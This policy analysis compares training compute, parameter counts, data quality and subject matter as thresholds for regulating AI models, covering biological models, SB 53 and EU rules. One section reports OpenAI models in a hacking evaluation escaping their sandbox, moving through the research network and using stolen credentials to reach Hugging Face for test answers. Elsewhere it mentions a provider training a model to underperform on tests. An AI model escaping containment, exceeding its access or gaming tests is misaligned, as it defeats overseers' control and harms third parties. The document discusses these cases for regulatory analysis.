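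But small models cannot show much about advanced abilities. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, models trained on most datasets score above chance on MMLU only at about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, and finding flaws in software is far harder than MMLU. The ranking of datasets might also change between 7 billion parameters and the size of a frontier model. And the sample would leave out the problems and feedback used in reinforcement learning.

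Unlike researchers, providers trying to avoid designation would also have an incentive to make their data look bad. Mohri and colleagues found that added junk hurts small models much more than large ones, given enough training. A provider could therefore mix junk into its data, accept some wasted compute, and get a poor result from the reference model without doing much harm to the real one.

The Commission would need many training runs at different scales to turn the results into a compute multiplier. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 53 models per dataset. The Commission could then adjust a provider's compute for data quality, so that 6 × 10^24 operations with a multiplier of 2 would count as 1.2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler discuss a broader adjustment, called effective compute, that also accounts for better algorithms. They advised regulators not to use it yet, because there is no agreed performance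 measure to base it on and outsiders lack the access to calculate it. The AI Act's presumption refers to actual operations, so an adjusted figure could only support a designation under Annex XIII.

The Commission could also ask experts to read a random sample. If three experts each spent three minutes on each of 1,000 documents, the work would take 150 hours in total. A sample of that size can estimate the share of garbled or plainly false pages to within about three percentage points. The experts can also check whether the data matches the filtering record, and notice gaps in language or subject that would not show up in a test score.

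People are much less reliable at predicting which text will make a capable model. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for this. People also disagree with the automatic ratings they might be asked to confirm. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's on a scale of 0 to 5. These were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the usual gap may be smaller.

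For most designations, the filtering record and a short expert check would probably be enough, with benchmark results counting for more. A reference model is worth its cost mainly when the provider's model is unfinished or the Commission suspects the provider has trained that model to do badly on tests.

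## How the subject matter of training data bears on risk

Two models with equal parameter counts, training tokens and training compute can still differ greatly in how much they could help someone cause harm if only one of them learned about a dangerous subject. The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers have removed one area from a training dataset while keeping the model's size and the amount of training the same. The resulting model did about as well as before on general tests but much worse on questions about that area. American policy briefly accounted for subject matter by setting a separate compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

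### The biological threshold

Section 4.2(b) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, one-thousandth of that.

Biological sequence data record the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins. DNA can be written in an alphabet of four letters, and proteins in an alphabet of 20, one for each amino acid. A model can learn to predict missing or upcoming letters in these sequences, much as a language model predicts words. It can then help researchers design a new protein or judge what a mutation does.

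The lower figure made sense because biological models are much smaller than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred of them soon after the order. The largest was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It had 100 billion parameters and was trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the biological threshold but less than a hundredth of the general one. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold.

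Nothing similar appears to have replaced the rule since President Trump revoked the order. Federal policy on biological risk now deals mainly with laboratories and their suppliers. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes a plan to require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders and customers. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. A June 2026 order concerns AI models directly, but its 30-day government review of new frontier models is entirely voluntary, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter.

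### What "primarily" measures

The order's wording works well for a model that learns only from proteins. For a mixed dataset, whether the wording applies depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a developer trains once on a trillion amino acids and three times on three terabytes of English. Protein models usually treat each amino acid as a token, and each takes one byte to store as a letter, so the proteins amount to a trillion tokens and one terabyte. English text has about 4.5 bytes per token, so three terabytes is about 0.67 trillion tokens. The proteins are therefore the larger part of the dataset by tokens, but the English is larger by bytes and by tokens processed in training.

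| Unit | Protein data | English text | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes | 25% |
| Unique tokens | 1 trillion | 0.67 trillion | 60% |
| Tokens seen | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 33% |

The dataset is primarily biological only if one counts unique tokens. Measuring compute would give the same result as counting all tokens processed in training, including repeats, since a model does roughly the same arithmetic for every token. Bytes are the worst choice because they depend on the file format. DNA has only four letters, so a developer could store each in two bits instead of eight and reduce the biological share without removing any data.

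Training in stages adds another problem. A company might take a language model that someone else trained with 10^24 operations and train it further on protein data with 2 × 10^23. The second stage uses only biological data and exceeds the threshold by itself, but it accounts for 17% of the total operations. The order did not specify whether to assess the second stage alone or all the training together.

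The largest gap concerns models trained on a large amount of biological data and an even larger amount of other data. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids each, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. If a developer included all of them in a general dataset of 10 trillion tokens, only 14% of the data would be biological. Training the model with 10^25 operations would then use about 1.4 × 10^24 on protein data, which is 14 times the biological threshold. Yet the model would not be trained primarily on biological data, and its total training compute would be well below 10^26 operations.

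Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was already a smaller case of this kind. It took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included large protein and gene databases. But most of its data was ordinary text, so Epoch AI thought the lower threshold probably did not apply. Epoch AI says such a mixed model may be as good at biology as the smaller specialised models that the rule did cover, or better, but this is uncertain.

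A drafter could close this gap by counting only the operations spent on biological sequences, whatever their share of the total. But a model trained with 10^26 operations would then cross the threshold if 0.1% of its tokens were sequences, which might happen by accident if the developer collected enough scientific web pages. Every developer of a large model would therefore have to check its data for sequences.

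### ESM3 and Evo 2

EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a protein model, in 2024, while the order was in force. The model designed a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) gives the model's size as 98 billion parameters, its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations and its dataset as 771 billion unique tokens.

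Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, followed in February 2025, just after the order lapsed. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two versions, one with 40 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both used a dataset of about 8.8 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA), with one token per letter.

The next table uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token. For ESM3, the number of tokens seen is calculated from the reported compute.

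| Model | Unique tokens in dataset | Tokens seen | Compute from tokens seen | Compute if one used unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion | 0.77 trillion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | 8.8 trillion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | 8.8 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The two larger models are far above 10^23 by either count. ESM3's training covered its data more than twice on average, so using the dataset's size would understate its compute by more than half. The smaller Evo 2 was trained on only about a quarter as many tokens as its dataset contains, so using the dataset's size would overstate its compute and put it well above the threshold.

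By the correct method, the smaller Evo 2 is just above the threshold, at 1.008 × 10^23 operations. If its exact parameter count were 6.9 billion instead of 7 billion, the estimate would be 9.9 × 10^22, and the rule would not apply. The formula isn't accurate enough to settle this, especially as Evo 2 is not a standard transformer. It combines attention with another kind of operation and was trained partly on stretches of DNA a million letters long. A regulator would need the developer's hardware records to determine whether the model crossed the threshold.

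Evo 1.5, an earlier model in the same series, is a simpler case of repeated data. According to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, its developers made it by training Evo 1 further on the same roughly 300 billion nucleotides, which raised the number of tokens processed in training from 315 billion to 470 billion.

ESM3 is also a hard case for the phrase "biological sequence data" because it learns from proteins' shapes and functions as well as their sequences. Its developers converted the shapes into strings of letters so that the model could process them as tokens. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that the training data included hundreds of millions of synthetic examples, such as shapes that another program had predicted. If most of the tokens described shapes, a lawyer could argue that the data was not primarily sequences, though this would be a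 strange reason to exempt a protein model.

### Which biology a model learned

Knowing that a model was trained on biological data, and with how much compute, still reveals little about its danger, because most biological data is harmless. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 was bad at predicting the sequences of such viruses, and that its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the effects that laboratories had measured. It was competitive with the best comparable models on human and bacterial proteins.

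No public version of Evo 2 was trained on those viruses, so this is not a controlled experiment. But the model's weakness is in the area the developers removed from the training data, even though they trained it with over 20 times the number of operations in the biological threshold.

LucaVirus is nearly the reverse. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes it as a billion-parameter model trained on about 15.7 million viral sequences, most of those scientists have catalogued. Those sequences would have to average about a million tokens each for one pass of training to reach 10^23 operations. Most viral genomes are far shorter, so the model is almost certainly well below the order's threshold. The paper presents LucaVirus as a tool for studying viruses, and that work can help with vaccines and disease surveillance. Still, the threshold would have covered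 the larger model, which learned little about human viruses, but not LucaVirus.

### AlphaFold 2 and domain-specific thresholds

A specialised model can excel at its task even if it is tiny compared with language models. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. It has about 93 million parameters, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-3, and its estimated training compute is a few times 10^21 operations, far below the biological threshold. In 2020 it did so well in CASP, a regular contest in predicting protein shapes, that it changed the field, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers later adapted it to predict which mutations in human proteins cause disease.

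Heim and Koessler ask two questions about any threshold for a single domain. One is whether more compute reliably produces more capability, and so more risk, in that domain. The other is how many developers could reach the threshold, because a rule that covers hundreds of small laboratories may be impossible to enforce.

Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold would suit biological models. They doubt that it would suit specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2. There is little research on how these tools scale, and data quality matters much more for them than for general-purpose models. They also need about a hundred times less compute, so many developers could train them. Heim and Koessler think a threshold could make more sense for large models trained on a lot of sequence data, such as ESM3, though they found little research on scaling there either.

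EvolutionaryScale found that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder protein design problems than smaller ones, which offers some support for that distinction. These results come from the model's developer and cover a single family of models, so they offer little basis for comparing different families.

Epoch AI has since become more sceptical of compute as a measure in biology. Its first survey found that the compute used for biological models had grown eight- to tenfold each year. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, covered a larger set of more than 360 models and instead found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, followed by a slowdown. The latest survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI concludes there that progress seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than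 on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

Most of the models in that survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Where compute is known, it ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and a run at the top of that range costs several million dollars. A run at 10^23 might therefore cost less than a million, which many companies and some universities could afford. About a fifth of the models are modified versions of existing ones, most often of ESM-2, an earlier protein model. A developer who adapts ESM-2 may use very little additional compute, so a threshold would be unlikely to cover the resulting model.

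Epoch AI sorts these models by what they do, using nine categories adapted from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by the policy research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The categories include protein engineering and predicting the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads. Pathogen prediction is a fairly small category, but Epoch AI considers it particularly relevant to biosecurity. A regulator can learn more about possible misuse from a model's category than from its parameter count, but somebody has to examine each model to categorise it.

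Few developers of these tools take their own precautions. Only 1.4% of models other than large language models had any documented safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models. A law with a general compute threshold therefore mostly covers the companies that already do the most to address biological risk.

### Narrow models in the EU

In its guidelines, the European Commission also considers subject matter, but uses it to exempt narrow models, even those trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its examples include the transcription model described earlier, models that play chess or video games, and models of the weather or other physical systems.

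This exclusion is reasonable for a chess model. But a protein or DNA model may also be excluded, because it is narrow and produces biological sequences instead of text, images or video. ESM3 was trained with ten times the compute of the Commission's threshold, yet it probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that the Act mentions biological risks when it discusses systemic risk, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Those provisions could therefore apply to a chatbot that also handles protein sequences, but would not apply to a more capable specialised model.

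### Experiments that change only the subject matter

Existing models differ in many ways besides the subject matter of their training data, so comparing them can't establish how much that subject matter contributes to risk. Several research teams have therefore trained pairs of language models that differ only in whether the data includes a chosen subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public experiment. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, using about 3 × 10^22 operations per model. One model learned from the whole dataset. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to biological threats.

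1. A program searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up. About 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage contained at least two of them.
2. Under the strict filter, the researchers removed all of these documents. Under a gentler one, a classifier reviewed them first and allowed the harmless ones back in.
3. The filtered models repeated a small part of the remaining text, so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

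The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Models can often guess the answers from the form of the questions. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Random guessing scores about 25%.

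| Test | No filter | Strict filter throughout | Strict filter, then gentler in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, hard to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the second test, filtering removed essentially all of the measurable knowledge. The general scores hardly changed, and the average rose slightly with the gentler filter. All three models have the same parameter count and saw the same number of tokens, and filtering added less than 1% to the compute, so one couldn't tell the models apart by any of the usual measures.

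Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful documents and replaced them from a larger pool, so that each filtered model had the same number of training examples as its unfiltered counterpart. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Scores on MMLU, code and prose did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

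This is weaker evidence than the fall in *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because the unfiltered model had so little knowledge to begin with. The result is also hard to compare with others because Anthropic describes the models only as medium-sized.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a follow-up study, examined how the effect changes with scale in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have no dangerous abilities to remove, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving the rest of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within them.

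Removing medical tokens from the largest model's training data made it about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

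If the largest model had 20 training tokens per parameter, its training took about 4 × 10^20 operations. On medicine, it performed like a model trained with about 6 × 10^16 operations, so a single compute figure for the whole model would greatly overstate its medical ability. The slowdown from filtering also grew with model size, which suggests that filtering may matter more for large models. However, nobody has published such a test near frontier scale.

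All three experiments measure knowledge, but causing harm takes more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stress that their questions don't directly measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, which may also require reasoning and tool use. Their filtered models could still use threat-related information in documents they were given, so filtering may do little to limit a model that has a search tool. Later training can also restore some of the excluded knowledge.

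Filtering training data seems to be less effective at preventing harmful behaviour than at keeping facts out of a model. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise information to answer a technical question, but not to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, the subject matter of the data is a useful guide to risk in fields such as virology, where the facts come from a small set of documents, but a poor guide to a model's general tendency to behave harmfully.

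### Sorting datasets by hazard

A rule based on biological sequences treats a cabbage genome the same as an influenza virus genome. One way to distinguish them is to classify the data itself. A 2026 proposal for biosecurity data levels would do this, much as laboratories use biosafety levels to set stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Most biological data would remain open, while access rules would become stricter for the small part most relevant to dangerous pathogens.

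Such levels could also help define which models a law covers. A rule might apply to any model trained on data above a certain level, whatever its parameter count or compute. Before training starts, a developer knows what data it will use, as well as how much compute. *Five Things* reports a related proposal for developers to assess the risks of a biological model before they build it.

One objection to excluding data is that the same data serves good and bad purposes. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one of its team's earlier models using coronavirus proteins, and that the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization had designated them. The exclusion that makes Evo 2 safer also makes it useless for this kind of work. As a partial answer, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who keep a model on their own servers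 could leave sensitive material out of training and let trusted users' versions look it up in a separate database. This would not work for a model like Evo 2, whose developers publish the weights, and a database can't replace the patterns that a model learns from millions of sequences.

Scientists may also object that restrictions would damage open research. Universities build most of the publicly documented biological models, and 46% of the models in Epoch AI's latest survey come with their training data. Other researchers need that data to check the results. Restrictions would do little about files that people have already downloaded, so hazard levels would be most useful for new data.

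The hardest problem is probably deciding what belongs in each level. In *Deep Ignorance*, the list of terms flagged about nine times as many documents in the main training stage as the most lenient version of the filter removed. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested several classifiers on artificial examples, and a large language model following written instructions scored best. But when they used it as a second check on real documents, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the real documents differed from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too subtle to specify in simple instructions.

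Sequences should be easier to classify than prose, since a database normally records which organism each sequence came from. Measurements of what a sequence does are harder to classify, because their relevance to misuse may depend on which other data a developer combines them with.

Access rules for public databases would also miss data that companies keep private. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes private data as an increasingly important source of capability in biological AI. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company related to DeepMind, attributed large gains in its latest system partly to data it has not released. Boltz, another developer, has agreed to train models on Pfizer's data. NTI warns that reliance on private data could concentrate advanced capabilities in a few wealthy companies. Regulators could learn what these datasets contain only if the law required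 developers to describe them.

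## How the measures compare when a definition is drafted or applied

Training compute is still the best single number for deciding which models a regulator should look at first, but it now misses some of the most capable ones. A parameter or data threshold would probably catch few of these. Capability tests and rules based on a company's size are better at catching them, although tests come late and company size is a poor guide to any particular model.

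### Seven criteria and a first set of ratings

Heim and Koessler compare possible measures on seven criteria. A good measure tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to evade, is known before training, can be checked by outsiders, rises with development cost, and seldom needs updating. The cost criterion is meant to protect small companies and universities, which will mostly fall outside a law whose threshold is expensive to reach. The 2024 ratings for the four main candidates follow.

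| Criterion | Parameters | Amount and quality of data | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Hard to evade | Medium | Medium to high | High | Low to medium |
| Known before training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only before release |
| Outsiders can check it | High | Medium to high | High | Medium |
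| Tracks cost | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Medium to high |
| How often it needs updating | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Compute scores at least as well as parameter count and dataset size in every row of the table, and capability tests score higher than compute only for tracking risk. But Heim and Koessler call the table a "first-pass ranking", and some entries are hard to interpret. They rate each measure assuming that everything else about the model stays the same, but a dense model's compute and number of training tokens together determine its parameter count, so the parameter count can't vary on its own. They also rate capability tests "medium" for ease of measurement, although they call such testing "very challenging" in the text.

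Later evidence changes several of the entries for parameters and data. The revised ratings below are judgements too.

| Entry | 2024 rating | Revised rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters: easy to measure | High | High for dense models, medium for others | Total and active counts can differ more than tenfold |
| Parameters: outsiders can check | High | High for open-weight models, low for closed ones | Outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more |
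| Parameters: tracks cost | Medium to high | Low to medium | Qwen3-1.7B took more compute to train than GPT-3, which is a hundred times larger |
| Parameters: needs updating | Medium | High | Small new models regularly match much larger old ones |
| Data size: outsiders can check | Medium to high | Low, unless the developer publishes the data | A model's files do not show how many tokens it saw |
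| Data quality: easy to measure | Medium, jointly with size | Low | The best measures require training a model |

The original table has no row for the subject matter of the training data. Subject matter would rate well for tracking particular risks, such as help with biological weapons, and a developer knows it before training.

### The criteria in California's law

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, beginning by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology lists five factors it must take into account:

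- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law;
- comments from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply;
- how simple it is to tell;
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three are also in Heim and Koessler's list, but their criterion on evasion is missing. The purposes of the definitions reflect risk and cost, since "frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development and "large frontier developer" well-resourced companies.

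Parameter count does fairly well on the five factors, at least for open-weight models. Company revenue does better, because a company knows last year's figure before it starts training and usually has accounts to prove it. Capability tests do badly because they can't be run until the model exists. Relying on the factors alone could therefore lead the department to a measure that is available early, simple and verifiable but fails to pick out frontier models. It would make more sense to first identify the measures that serve the definition's purpose, then use the factors to choose among them.

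The first factor is also a reason to keep the threshold unchanged. The department must align its recommendation with a definition in federal law as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The FRONTIER Act would set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could raise but not lower. If Congress passed it, California would have a reason to keep the same figure even if that figure had become too high. The department can only recommend a change, and making one requires a new law.

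### Four models under four rules

The next table applies four numerical rules to real models. It ignores the other conditions in the laws that have used these numbers.

| Model | Total parameters | Training compute | At least 1 billion parameters | "Tens of billions" of parameters | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, small and overtrained | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
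| Llama 3.1 405B, large and dense | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3, mixture of experts | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ESM3, biological | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Neither the lowest nor the highest rule distinguishes between these models, because a threshold of a billion parameters covers all of them, including one small enough for a phone, and a threshold of 10^26 operations covers none.

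DeepSeek-V3 is about the best example in favor of a parameter threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although training it took less than a tenth of the compute. A training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore covers Llama but misses DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model, while a parameter threshold of "tens of billions" covers both. But the parameter threshold has a similar flaw, because it covers OpenAI's gpt-oss and misses the much smaller Qwen model that matched it.

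Whether a rule should cover ESM3 depends on what the law is for. A general parameter threshold covers ESM3 only because the model is large, and would miss a smaller model trained on more dangerous data.

If a rule covers a company unnecessarily, the company has to do paperwork and perhaps pay for tests. But if a rule misses a dangerous model, officials may not learn of it until it does harm. Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should trigger duties that are cheaper and easier to reverse. They would let a developer drop precautions that later turn out to be unnecessary.

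Any fixed threshold also creates what critics of SB 53 call a regulatory cliff, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A developer that expects to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations can avoid the law by training slightly less, with almost no loss in capability.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Laws often combine measures, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" matters as much as the thresholds. Suppose a law should cover ten out of 100 models. A compute test finds eight of the ten and wrongly covers nine of the other 90. A parameter test finds seven and wrongly covers 18. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, combining them gives the following average results.

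| Rule | Rightly covered, out of 10 | Wrongly covered, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 9 |
| Parameters alone | 7 | 18 |
| Compute *and* parameters | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Compute *or* parameters | 9.4 | 25.2 |

A definition that requires a model to meet both tests excludes almost every harmless model, but it also misses nearly half of those that matter. If meeting either test is enough, the definition covers almost all the models that matter, but most of the models it covers are harmless. In practice, compute and parameter tests misclassify many of the same models because compute partly depends on parameters. Combining them therefore changes less than the table suggests, in either direction. A second test helps most when it measures something quite different from the first.

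Under SB 53, a developer must exceed both the compute and the revenue threshold before most of the law's requirements apply (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company with $20 billion in revenue whose largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties as a frontier developer. A company with $400 million in revenue and a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would have only the basic duties.

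*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. It lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. A law that mainly collects information loses much more by leaving out leading models than by asking a few extra companies for documents, so a narrow definition may be the wrong choice for it.

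### Claude models under the Californian threshold

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute use. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the totals include post-training, as SB 53's definition does.

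Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. A commenter on the same forum thought Anthropic's largest models had probably exceeded the threshold. If one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but its models below the threshold are not frontier models, so duties tied to releasing a frontier model would not apply to them.

The disclosure is still a serious problem for the 10^26 threshold. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 covered only models beyond the frontier. They expected the frontier to move up. Two years later, several leading models from one of the strongest developers are still within or below the 2024 range. McCandlish says this is because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Gains could come faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms,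 even if training runs hardly grow.

Two of the 2024 ratings for compute therefore look too generous. The measure needs updating more often than "medium" implies. A cloud company can help a regulator check a developer's total, but outsiders without such records evidently estimate it badly.

### The incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, then used stolen credentials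 to enter Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

California did not require a report because, the state said, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames this on reliance on the 10^26 figure, according to 凤凰网. But KQED points to the law's definition of a reportable incident, which requires death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

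Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI has not published the models' training compute. But if KQED is right about the definition, lowering the compute threshold would not have made this incident reportable. The incident is better evidence for rewriting the incident rules than for replacing compute as the measure, and it does not support using parameter counts.

### Moves towards 10^25

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the bill, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

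In November, California published recommendations from a review that Governor Newsom had ordered. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to limit AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are more about what developers must do than about which models the rules cover. If some standards applied to every company, the compute threshold would only determine who has additional duties.

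AB 1, the first bill to follow, would also change the threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports the bill in *RTFB*, and summarises it as SB 53 with evaluators placed inside the companies, real enforcement and a threshold of 10^25.

Earlier research gives some support for a tenfold reduction. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for such improvements in the future. The main drawback is that more companies can afford 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler put the price of renting the chips at about $7 million in 2024, against $70 million for 10^26, and said that the cost of computing was halving roughly every two years. The European Commission's estimate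 for 10^25 was several times higher, at tens of millions of euros. Many companies that legislators would not call frontier developers could afford either amount, so a lower threshold would rely more on the revenue test to exclude them.

It would also still miss DeepSeek-V3.

### Whether parameters or data should return

If compute no longer identifies the leading models, returning to parameter count or dataset size would help only if the models that compute misses are unusually large or use unusually large datasets. There is little reason to expect either of models that lead because of better algorithms.

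Suppose training a model with a certain capability used to take 2 × 10^26 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 1.3 trillion parameters and be trained on 26 trillion tokens. If better methods then reduce the compute tenfold and the developer keeps the same ratio, the new model has about 410 billion parameters and is trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. It falls below 10^26 operations, and would also fall below a threshold of a trillion parameters or 10 trillion tokens. Parameters and data each fall by a factor of about three instead of ten, so their thresholds would go out of date more slowly in this idealised case. In practice, developers also shrink their models to save on running costs, so parameter counts fall faster.

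Mixtures of experts are a partial exception, because a developer can add experts without adding much compute. A rule covering models with either more than 10^26 operations or more than a trillion total parameters would add several strong open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It would also add Google's Switch Transformer from 2021, which is not powerful by today's standards. It is unclear how many Claude models it would add, because Anthropic does not publish their size and outside estimates vary widely. A developer could avoid the rule by training with fewer experts, though the model would store somewhat less knowledge.

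Dataset size is a less useful measure. A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would cover small models from 2024 and miss any model that achieved the same results with less but better text. Regulators would also find the quality of the text harder to judge than a model's capability.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker questioned whether training compute tracks risk closely, and warned that fixed thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker raises real problems, but argue that the essay misjudges what the thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. They think regulators should use compute only to select models for closer scrutiny, then use evaluations and risk assessments to determine what the developer has to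 do. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a full ecological risk assessment begins only after a contaminant's concentration passes a set level.

Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute is crude, because a first filter can include some harmless models. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about obsolescence. If evaluators test only models that pass the compute filter, the two steps amount to an "and" rule, and a capable model that used little compute never gets tested. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models may be dangerous and expect other kinds of regulation to deal with part of the problem. That is harder to accept now that the exceptions include some of the leading general-purpose models and are no longer just narrow, specialised ones.

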